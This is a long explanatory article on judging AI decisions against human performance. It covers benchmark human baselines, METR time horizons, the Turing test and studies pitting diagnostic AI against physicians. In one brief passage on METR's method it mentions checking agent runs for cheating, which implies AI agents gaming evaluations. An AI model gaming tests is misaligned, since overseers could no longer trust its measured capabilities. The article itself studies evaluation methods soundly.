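# Human-level performance as a standard for judging AI decisions, and the alternatives to it

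## What does it mean to judge an AI's decisions by human performance?

Human-level performance is the usual standard for judging decisions by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Evaluators give a system and a group of people the same task, score both, and count the system as good enough if its score matches or passes theirs. Companies use this standard to decide which work to automate, and researchers use it to measure progress.

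In *Companies want AI to be better than the average human*, the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn (2025) describes how two companies judge AI by human performance. The news agency Reuters has committed to using an AI tool in producing news only if the tool's average error rate is lower than that of people doing the same task. Translation software met this condition, so Reuters has begun to translate stories automatically. The oil company BP considered using a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text) to advise its safety and reliability engineers. As an experiment, BP gave the model the exam that all its safety engineers must take. The model scored 92%, well over the pass mark and above the human average.

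By the Reuters rule, that score would have been enough, but BP held back because of the 8% of questions the model missed. Its team did not know how often people would have missed the same questions and could not find out why the model had, in a field where a mistake can be catastrophic.

A decision here is a choice, diagnosis, forecast or ruling that someone acts on without being certain it is right. Advice on whether to shut down a pump is a decision, and so is a smaller choice, such as which word to use in a translation that a news agency then publishes.

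To score decisions, researchers usually build a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The marks depend on a ground truth, the answers or outcomes that the markers treat as correct. The human baseline is the measured performance of the people the researchers compare the system with. A score of 92% is hard to interpret without a human baseline. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, therefore awards full points on its human-baseline item only if a benchmark reports human performance and explains how its makers measured it, including whether the people were average or expert.

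Baselines also have flaws. The average in *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on a set of abstract puzzles, reflects how paid internet workers typically did at the pay offered, and other people under other conditions might have scored differently. A system that scores above its baseline counts as superhuman on that task, even though it may not beat everyone at it, let alone at anything else. BP's model was superhuman at the safety exam only in this sense.

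### Human-level and human-like

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between human-level and human-like systems, which people often treat as the same in ordinary talk. A system is human-level if it matches or exceeds people's accuracy on a task. It is human-like if its judgments resemble people's, meaning that it makes similar errors, is unsure about similar cases, and varies in its answers much as a human population does. A system that solves mathematical problems correctly by inhuman methods is human-level but not human-like. A system can also be human-like without being human-level if it shares people's errors and doubts but scores below them.

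*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) observes that modern chess engines beat any human player, yet their play often differs from that of people and is hard even for experts to understand. By contrast, a program that copied a player rated 1100 on the website Lichess, blunders included, would be human-like but would lose most of its games against an average Lichess player, whose rating was about 1525 in 2020.

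The Maia chess programs learn from games between people to predict the next human move. The newest, Maia-3, predicts the move correctly in 57.1% of positions. No such program could reach 100%, because different players choose different moves in the same position.

The older Maia work also shows that lowering a machine's score to a human level does not make the machine human-like. A weakened chess engine may lose as often as a beginner does, but it makes its mistakes in different places. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, distinguish between the move a player should make in a position and the move a human will make. They made 15 versions of Stockfish, the leading engine, by limiting how far ahead each could search, and tested how well each version predicted the moves of people at different ratings. The stronger versions predicted better for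 players of almost every rating, including players much weaker than the engine.

### Levels of description, performance and competence

A system can also resemble people in how it works inside. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. In Marr's example, a cash register adds up prices (computational), perhaps by adding the rightmost digits first and carrying (algorithmic), using metal wheels or electronic circuits (implementational). Ying and colleagues point out that a machine can resemble people at one level but not the others. Their definition of human-like concerns behaviour, which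 they place closest to the computational level.

The levels can help explain errors that look senseless from outside. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. A person who can count 30 letters can also count 29. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to GPT-4's training, in which it had to predict the next piece of a text. The number 30 probably appears more often than 29 in human writing, so GPT-4 is more likely to give it as an answer. BP had no explanation of this kind for its 8%.

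A score also doesn't establish why a system performed as it did. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from the study of language and of infants between performance, which is what a system does, and competence, which is what it knows. Babies drop their toys, but when psychologists show them one object resting on a surface and another floating in mid-air, they stare longer at the floating one. The babies know about gravity, but their poor control of their hands conceals this competence.

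*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", because that word is contested when applied to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or a well-prepared student panics and fails.

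*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two mistakes people can make when judging machines. They may read human abilities into a system's output too easily, or dismiss an ability because it does not take a recognisably human form. Someone looking at BP's result could make the first mistake by taking the 92% as proof that the model understands safety engineering, or the second by taking the unexplained 8% as proof that it does not.

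### The possible standards

BP's model can pass or fail depending on what one measures it against.

- **The human score.** The model passes, because 92% is above the average of the people who took the exam.
- **The human pattern.** The model passes only if it tends to miss the questions that engineers miss, or if it reaches its answers by reasoning as they do.
- **A normative standard.** This is a rule for what the right decision is, drawn from outcomes, logic or probability and not from what people do, so the model passes if its advice turns out to be correct and hangs together.
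- **The joint result.** The model passes if engineers who use it decide better than they would without it, and ideally better than either the engineers or the model would alone.

A normative standard can work without any human score. In probability theory, for example, the chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not must add up to 100%. If a model puts the chance that a valve will fail this year at 30% and the chance that it will not at 80%, at least one of the figures is wrong, whatever an engineer would have said. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probability judgments systematically broke rules of this kind, and that people's judgments break them in a similar way, so a system could be human-like on this test and still be wrong.

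Which standards can be used depends on the task. Mathematical proof has a normative standard of correctness, and Ying and colleagues think that reproducing human errors there may do harm. There is no such standard for whether a joke is funny or an act is morally permissible, so they hold that an AI's answers to these questions need to be compared with the spread of human answers.

### How beating people became the sign of success

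Human performance has been a standard for judging machines since the field of AI began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The man's success rate is therefore the baseline for the machine. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the 70% figure many people remember comes from a separate prediction. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

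Turing's imitation game rewards a machine for resembling a person, so superhuman ability can be a handicap. Turing foresaw that an interrogator might identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, and answered that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could still play the game well.

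Machines now pass the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to pose as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, participants picked it in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the real human. Without those instructions, they picked it in 36%. Participants judged most accurately when they relied on how the other party handled questions, or on its ignorance and errors, because not knowing something was a fairly good sign of being human.

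Chess shifted attention from how closely a machine resembled a human to how well it performed. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in a match, and whether its moves looked human did not affect the result. In 2016 the company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

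Most tasks have no opponent to defeat, so researchers use benchmarks instead. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images, became a standard test for vision, and SuperGLUE became one for language. On ImageNet, a system labels the pictures and is scored on the share it gets right. When a benchmark includes a human score, a system that exceeds it appears to have beaten people. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reported on a review of more than 50 benchmarks and said progress had nearly stopped on most of them. The best system on ImageNet reached 91% in 2021, and the top score rose by 0.1 percentage points the next year. On a test of answering questions about pictures, the top model scored 84.3%, compared with a human baseline of about 80%.

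The Humies, awarded annually since 2004, are prizes for "human-competitive" results in evolutionary computation, a family of methods that improve solutions by variation and selection. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus now considers that label mostly obsolete, because matching people is the minimum expected on most digital tasks. He suggests instead calling people "AI-competitive" where they still keep up with the best machines.

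### Kahn's dilemma

BP hesitated even though its model had already beaten the human average. Kahn argues from cases like this that people want AI systems to make superhuman decisions in a human-like way, and that current methods make it difficult to build systems that do both. He thinks an AI system is best compared to an alien, rather than an intern or a colleague, because it is brilliant at some things but lacks a human understanding of them.

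Whether a system can be both human-like and superhuman at the same task depends on what "human-like" means. If it means making the errors that people make, no system can be fully human-like and superhuman, because it has to avoid some of those errors to score higher. If it means reasoning in steps that an engineer could follow, the definitions allow a system to do that and still outscore every engineer. In Marr's terms, the quality of the answer and the method of reaching it belong to different levels, and the difficulty is in building such a system.

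In chess, Monroe and colleagues used a single network design both to play well and to predict human moves. It added more than 100 Elo rating points to the engine Leela Chess Zero, which went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments, and it gave Maia-3 its record at predicting human moves. But they trained a separate model for each task, one on games that an engine played against itself and the other on games between people.

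## How is human performance measured, and is the comparison fair?

BP could compare its model's 92% with a human average because its engineers had already taken the same exam. Most benchmarks have no existing human scores, so their makers have to produce a baseline themselves. They recruit, train and pay people, choose which items those people see, decide how much time and help to allow, and combine the answers into one score. Any of these choices can shift the baseline by several points, and claims of superhuman performance often rest on a lead of only a few points.

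### How SuperGLUE got its human scores

SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, has ten English tasks and a human score for each. By 2023 the best systems outscored people on six tasks, and people ranked eighth overall. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a paper on natural language understanding (NLU), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from.

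SuperGLUE's human scores for six tasks came from crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online. The other four scores came from the papers that introduced those tasks, which had measured human performance in different ways. For Word in Context (WiC), which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the annotators were not lexicographers and had no dictionary senses to consult. A language system had to beat whoever had taken the job, rather than a top expert like the world chess champion Deep Blue faced.

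The crowd workers practised on 30 examples per task, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test. For Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), which asks whether one sentence follows from another, workers practised on 20 examples and needed to score 65% to qualify. Developers, meanwhile, had tuned the leading systems specifically for these tasks.

Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading task with 2,257 workers, to $23.75 an hour on the six tasks that SuperGLUE's makers ran themselves. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low wage explains part of the machines' lead on ReCoRD, where the best system scored 96.4 and people scored 91.7. Their explanation is plausible, but settling the question would require rerunning the task with people at better pay.

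On most tasks, people also answered far fewer questions than the machines did, and the researchers did not always combine the human answers in the same way.

| Task | Items people answered | How the answers became one score | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 100, or 3% of the test set | majority of 5 workers | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE | 500, about 17% | majority of 5 workers | 93.6 | 96.0 |
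| WiC | 300, about 21% | average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences) | all 166 | majority of 4 native speakers | 81.8 | 89.6 |

If people's true accuracy on BoolQ is 89%, their scores on random samples of 100 questions will vary by chance, falling between about 83% and 95% about 19 times out of 20. The best system's score of 92.4% is well inside that range, so the BoolQ figures cannot establish that the system was more accurate than people.

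The method of combining answers can matter even more. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real annotators get the same hard items wrong. Still, the 80% on WiC is the accuracy of a typical individual, while the 93.6% on RTE is the accuracy of a small group's combined answers, and a system could easily score above an individual but below a group.

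The official answers used for scoring are sometimes wrong. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A careful reader would answer no and be marked wrong, but an AI system may still give the official answer, because in training it can learn accidental patterns between questions and answers that no person would notice.

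Declerck and colleagues conclude that conditions like these held people back and helped the machines. That seems right for pay, practice and faulty answers. But screening out weak workers and taking majority votes help people, and a small sample can make the human score too high or too low. The machines' largest lead in the table was 7.8 points, on MultiRC. People had answered every item in that test and voted on the result, so neither the sample nor the counting explains the gap. Carelessness might explain it. The annotators got 18.2% wrong on a task with only two possible answers, and nobody reported what they earned.

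### Giving people and machines the same test

It is easier to give people and programs the same questions than to test them under the same conditions. Workers who took SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia articles, were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, and there is no obvious way to put a program under equivalent time pressure.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) offers three principles for the human side of studies that compare people with algorithms. The first is to consider how the two differ on the task. People get tired and forget things, but they also bring outside knowledge. A driver looking for pedestrians knows what the street signs mean and so where people are likely to step out, which a program trained only to spot pedestrians does not. A test that strains people's memory unnecessarily will understate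 their ability, and one that lets them draw on a lifetime of experience may make the algorithm look worse than it is.

The next principle is to match the trials by giving humans and the AI the same items where possible, and otherwise items of the same kind and difficulty. The equipment should match too, because a blurry image on a small screen is a different test. Finally, researchers should run the human part as psychologists run experiments: pilot it, shuffle the items, include easy questions to detect people who have stopped paying attention, keep their own colleagues out of the sample, and report how much the participants varied. Cowley and colleagues mention one claim of superhuman image classification that rested on a single human annotator, which leaves no way to tell whether another person would have done better.

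How far to go in removing human weaknesses depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who wants to know what people can do should test them when they are rested and attentive. Reuters wanted to know what its staff actually produce, so its baseline should include mistakes made at the end of a shift.

Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, thinks that people compare AI with real human performance in benchmarks, but with an ideal human when they discuss replacing human decisions. Collins looked at the data behind a study comparing ChatGPT with physicians who answer questions on a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and one physician answered a patient worried about pain on sneezing with little more than "no". The study measured what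 physicians type on Reddit, which is a poor guide to what they tell patients in person.

Some researchers compare people and machines to learn how each of them works, and then the demands are stricter. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, ask researchers to do the following:

- Isolate the property they are interested in, because a person and a neural network differ in many ways at once.
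- Align the conditions, including how long people see an image and how much each side has already learned.
- Keep apart what is sufficient for a task and what is necessary, since a method that works need not be the one people use.
- Test whether a finding holds for other images and tasks.
- Watch for their own human bias when they choose the test and read the results.

Funke and colleagues drew figures out of straight lines and tested whether people and a neural network could tell if the main figure was closed or had a gap. People were right 88% of the time and the network 99.95%. The network's score is weak evidence that it had learned what a closed shape is, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines. People did as well with white lines as with black. The researchers then built a second network that could use only patches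 of 33 by 33 pixels, which are too small to follow an outline around. It still reached nearly 90%, largely by detecting loose ends on short lines, so a task that seemed to test the perception of whole shapes could largely be solved without it.

Comparisons can also be biased against machines. Earlier researchers had reported a difference between how people and networks recognise objects, but it disappeared when Funke and colleagues made the conditions more equal. Other groups had found that networks failed at judging whether two shapes were the same. Funke and colleagues took a standard network already trained on ImageNet and trained it on 28,000 examples of each problem, and it reached high accuracy on all of them. People need only a few examples, but they have also spent a lifetime looking at things, so it isn't clear what an equal amount of training would be.

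### When people supply the right answers

Even a perfectly matched test can mislead if its ground truth consists of human labels. Andrew Ng saw this at Landing AI, a company that automates visual inspection in factories, where experts disagreed about whether a mark counted as a scratch. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, Ng argues that if a model agrees with such labels 91% of the time and a person 90%, the model is not necessarily better than people in practice.

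Ng's *Data-Centric AI Development* gives an example from speech recognition. Suppose that 70% of the people who transcribe a certain hesitation write "um" and 30% write "erm". If one transcriber supplies the official answer and another is the human being tested, they agree when both write "um" (0.7² = 0.49) or both write "erm" (0.3² = 0.09), so human accuracy is 58%. A machine that always writes "um" agrees with the official answer 70% of the time, so it scores 12 points higher even though it has not heard anything that people missed.

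The sum works for any split between two labels. If a share *p* of labellers choose the commoner label, a machine that always gives that label leads people by

(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The machine's lead is zero when labellers all agree or split evenly, and it peaks at 12.5 points when three quarters of them agree. Modest disagreement is enough to produce a newsworthy lead. If labellers split 70 to 30 on a quarter of a test's items, and people and the machine did equally well on the rest, the machine would lead by 3 points, close to its lead on BoolQ.

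SQuAD's first version used almost exactly this design. Its makers treated one worker's answer as the human entry and the other workers' answers to the same question as correct. The best systems scored 8.3 points higher than people, but Declerck and colleagues think the method probably underestimated the human score.

Ng proposes raising human performance before trying to beat it. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, the inspectors all dismiss scratches under 1 mm and all report those over 3 mm, but they disagree about the ones in between. If they settle on a cut-off of 1.5 mm, they will agree more often, and a model that learns from their labels will improve too. This works because a factory can decide what counts as a defect. On a moral or social question, the accurate answer may be that people disagree, and a rule that made them all give the same answer would only hide that.

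When a question has a true answer that nobody can look up, the rate at which people agree still puts an upper limit on their accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) starts from the case where researchers can observe how often annotators agree but not how often they are right. Suppose that two annotators are each right with probability *a* and err independently. Both are right with probability *a*², and they agree whenever both are right, so *a* cannot be higher than the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree 58% of the time, neither can be right more than about 76% of the time. The independence assumption fails when annotators share a misconception, because they will then agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement is poor evidence of the truth.

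### Why there is no single human level

Even if every baseline were sound, it would be a mistake to speak of a single human level, because people and machines are good at different things. A task usually needs several skills, and a machine that matches people on the whole task is likely to be well above them in some of those skills and below them in others. The early champion chess computers probably judged positions less well than the grandmasters they beat, and made up for it by searching through vastly more moves. Go programs that could beat the best professionals turned out to have a blind spot that average players could exploit once they knew of it.

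An overall score conceals differences between kinds of question, and it also depends on how many of each kind the test includes. Suppose a system scores 95% on factual questions and 60% on planning, while people score 80% and 75%. On a test with equal numbers of each, both average 77.5%, so the system is exactly human-level. With the same scores on each kind of question, the system averages 84.5% and people 78.5% if 70% of the questions are factual. If 70% are about planning, the system averages 70.5% and people 76.5%.

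Real results show the same pattern. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, note that leading models scored 85 to 88% on doctoral-level science questions, while experts average about 70%. On a test of finding answers on the web, the best systems of 2025 reached only 50 to 70% of human performance.

"Human-level" is a weak guide to an AI system's consequences, though it is defensible as a shorthand that everybody understands and does little harm when applied to a single narrow task. A system may speed up research or upset a labour market while it is still worse than people at much of the work, if it is good enough at the parts that used to take most of the time. Predicting when that will happen requires looking at how well systems do those parts.

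### A scale for the whole world population

Romero and colleagues keep people as the reference but replace the single average with a scale for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. The position of an item on a scale depends on *p*, the share of the world's population that would solve it:

*L* = −log_B(*p*)

With the base *B* set to 10, an item that everyone solves has level 0, one that 10% of people solve has level 1, one that 2% solve has level 1.7, and one that 1% solve has level 2. In one calibration step, the paper uses a version that puts every item half a level higher, but the distances between items stay the same. The logarithm separates high abilities that percentiles barely distinguish. An ability found in one person in a hundred and one found in one in ten thousand are both near the 100th percentile, but they are two levels apart.

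A language model first rates how much of each ability an item requires, following published rubrics. Each step up a scale was assumed to make success ten times rarer, but Romero and colleagues found that the steps were very uneven. They estimated that each step made success about 32 times rarer on the scale for the volume of material an item involves, and about 5 times rarer on the scale for knowledge. At level 3, about one person in 33,000 would therefore succeed on an item whose difficulty lay in volume, compared with one in 130 if it lay in knowledge. For comprehension the factor was close to 1, so items rated as harder were barely harder. Without a correction, a system at level 3 on two scales might look equally strong on both when it isn't.

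Nobody has tested a fair sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate *p* from published results of school tests, open reasoning tests and a large British health study. For each item, they give a language model the question, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and the share who succeeded. They then ask the model what that share would be for the world's population, given its ages, schooling, health and languages. Pollsters make a similar adjustment when they reweight a sample to resemble the electorate, but they use census figures, while this method relies mostly on the model's judgement.

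To check the method, the researchers gave models the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants or those from one country, and asked them to predict the result for everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, a set of open reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroup's unadjusted score was off by nearly 7. On TIMSS, the more international of the two, which tests school mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup scores, so they ranked the items less accurately.

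That result is awkward for a scale meant to cover the world. The check was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the total that the model had to predict, whereas most people in the world have never taken any of these tests. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western and English-speaking biases and that the errors grow with cultural distance. They think better models and data could close the gap. The formula is clear, but for now the value of *p* that goes into it is often a guess, and a skewed guess could make one culture's schooling the standard of difficulty for everyone.

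### Working time as a unit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the time a skilled person would need, not the time the system spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

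METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a single very slow attempt distorts less. METR then runs the agent on every task, six times each, and checks the runs for cheating. Last, it fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of human length *t*:

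P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is exactly one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

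In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. They estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

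METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing looks more secure than its estimates of their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR's average also leaves out people who tried and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR points to a bias in the other direction, because its contractors start each task without knowing the project, and someone who knew it would be quicker.

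A given increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming a steady relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A system could therefore go from handling 3-minute tasks to handling 30-minute tasks with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, required much more improvement.

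The tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a program can mark them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolation more than METR's own measurements, but a company that read "27 hours" as a promise about its own projects would be making the mistake he describes.

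This kind of measurement is getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Partly for this reason, test suites have few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those are estimated rather than measured. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the effect on METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, again with estimated human times.

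METR also added tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, although they placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The standard for tasks like these is the opinion of a few experts, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain hard to establish.

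## Which decisions do machines now make better than people?

Measuring human performance carefully is worthwhile only if outperforming people is the right standard for a machine. The best argument for that standard is that someone has to decide, and whoever decides will sometimes be wrong. A judge, for example, must release or detain a newly arrested defendant, and putting off the choice leaves the defendant in a cell. A machine should therefore be judged by whether it is wrong less often than the people who would otherwise decide, not by whether it is perfect.

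Suppose people get 15% of some kind of decision wrong and a machine gets 10% wrong. In 1,000 cases, people make 150 mistakes and the machine makes 100. A manager who rejects the machine because of its 100 mistakes accepts 150 mistakes by people instead, even if those are so familiar that nobody counts them.

A machine should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the job, working as they usually work. For a patient in a teaching hospital, that may be a team of specialists. For a patient in a remote village, it may be one nurse or nobody. The alternative is never an ideal decision-maker. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan notes, for example, that in American courts the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day, and that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

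This reasoning assumes that one mistake is about as bad as another, which is doubtful for self-driving cars. It also assumes that the choice is between a person and a machine, but doctors, for instance, can work with AI. Where both assumptions hold, the argument seems right, and the remaining task is to find out where machines decide better.

### Simple formulas against expert judgement

Machines were beating experts at some decisions long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions based on experts' judgment with those of a statistical formula. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the experts or better. In one study, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted new students' grades no better than a formula that used only high school rank and an aptitude test score.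 The counsellors had also seen other test results and interviewed the students.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies that compared formulas with experts in predicting health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts in 6 to 16%, with the rest close to a tie. Formulas kept their advantage over more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. By 2018 researchers widely accepted that statistical models generally predict better than people do, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites Meehl and Grove for this point.

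A formula with two inputs can match a professional who knows far more, partly because it gives the same answer to the same case every time. People also give weight to vivid details that turn out not to matter. Meehl's example of a case where an expert should beat the formula is a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. The formula will predict another visit, and anyone who knows about the leg will be right to overrule it. But experts too often think they have found such an exception, and most of their corrections make the prediction worse.

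In the many studies where the formula and people did equally well, the formula is still the better choice because it costs almost nothing to use. But these formulas relied on human work. People chose the outcome to predict, and in many cases an expert's observation of the patient was one of the inputs. The studies show that people are poor at combining information, but not that they are poor at their jobs overall.

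### Diagnosis

Diagnosis involves choosing what information to collect, and language models now do that too. Microsoft published a study of a system called MAI-DxO in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22% without it. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

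*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of the test. A case opens with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. The physician or AI system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician requests. If the diagnostician orders a test that the published case never mentioned, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

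Another language model marks the final answer against the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A mark of four or more counts as correct, since the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses, half of them made by people, and disagreed with the automatic marker on five, four of which it had marked too strictly. Having one AI system mark another therefore does little to explain the result.

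MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the panel's work. The panel's main benefit was lower cost. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% accuracy by itself, with an average bill of $7,850 per case, while the panel reached 79.9% for $2,397.

The human baseline is the weaker half of the comparison. The physicians in the 2025 version, who scored 20%, had a median of 12 years' experience, but they were all generalists. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that Microsoft barred them from using search engines and textbooks or asking colleagues. The 2026 figures give an idea of the effect of such a ban, since access to references raised physicians' scores by 14 points, though they were still 47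 points behind the AI. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that no specialists worked together on the difficult cases. In a hospital, a generalist would normally refer a patient whose case they could not solve. By the replacement argument, then, the AI should be compared with a specialist team on the hardest cases, and nobody tested one. A single physician is a more realistic comparison on the emergency cases, so the AI's 33-point lead there is better evidence for replacement than its larger lead on the journal's puzzles.

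Earlier results were much less favourable to machines. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita et al., 2025) pooled 83 studies published between 2018 and mid-2024. The AI models were right 52.1% of the time on average, about as often as non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points less often than experts. Most of the models were from the generation of GPT-4 or older, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they do show how much the result depends on which physicians the models are compared with. *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right* (Grawitch, 2026) adds that the models in the review differed considerably from one another, and that patients who cannot check a fluent answer can mistake it for an expert's.

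Cases from real patients are harder to find. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) included 76 patients from an emergency department. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, OpenAI's o1 model identified the diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, and the two physicians in 55.3% and 50.0%, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The model's lead of nine patients over the better physician is encouraging but could be partly due to chance. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model had only the messy health records available at the time.

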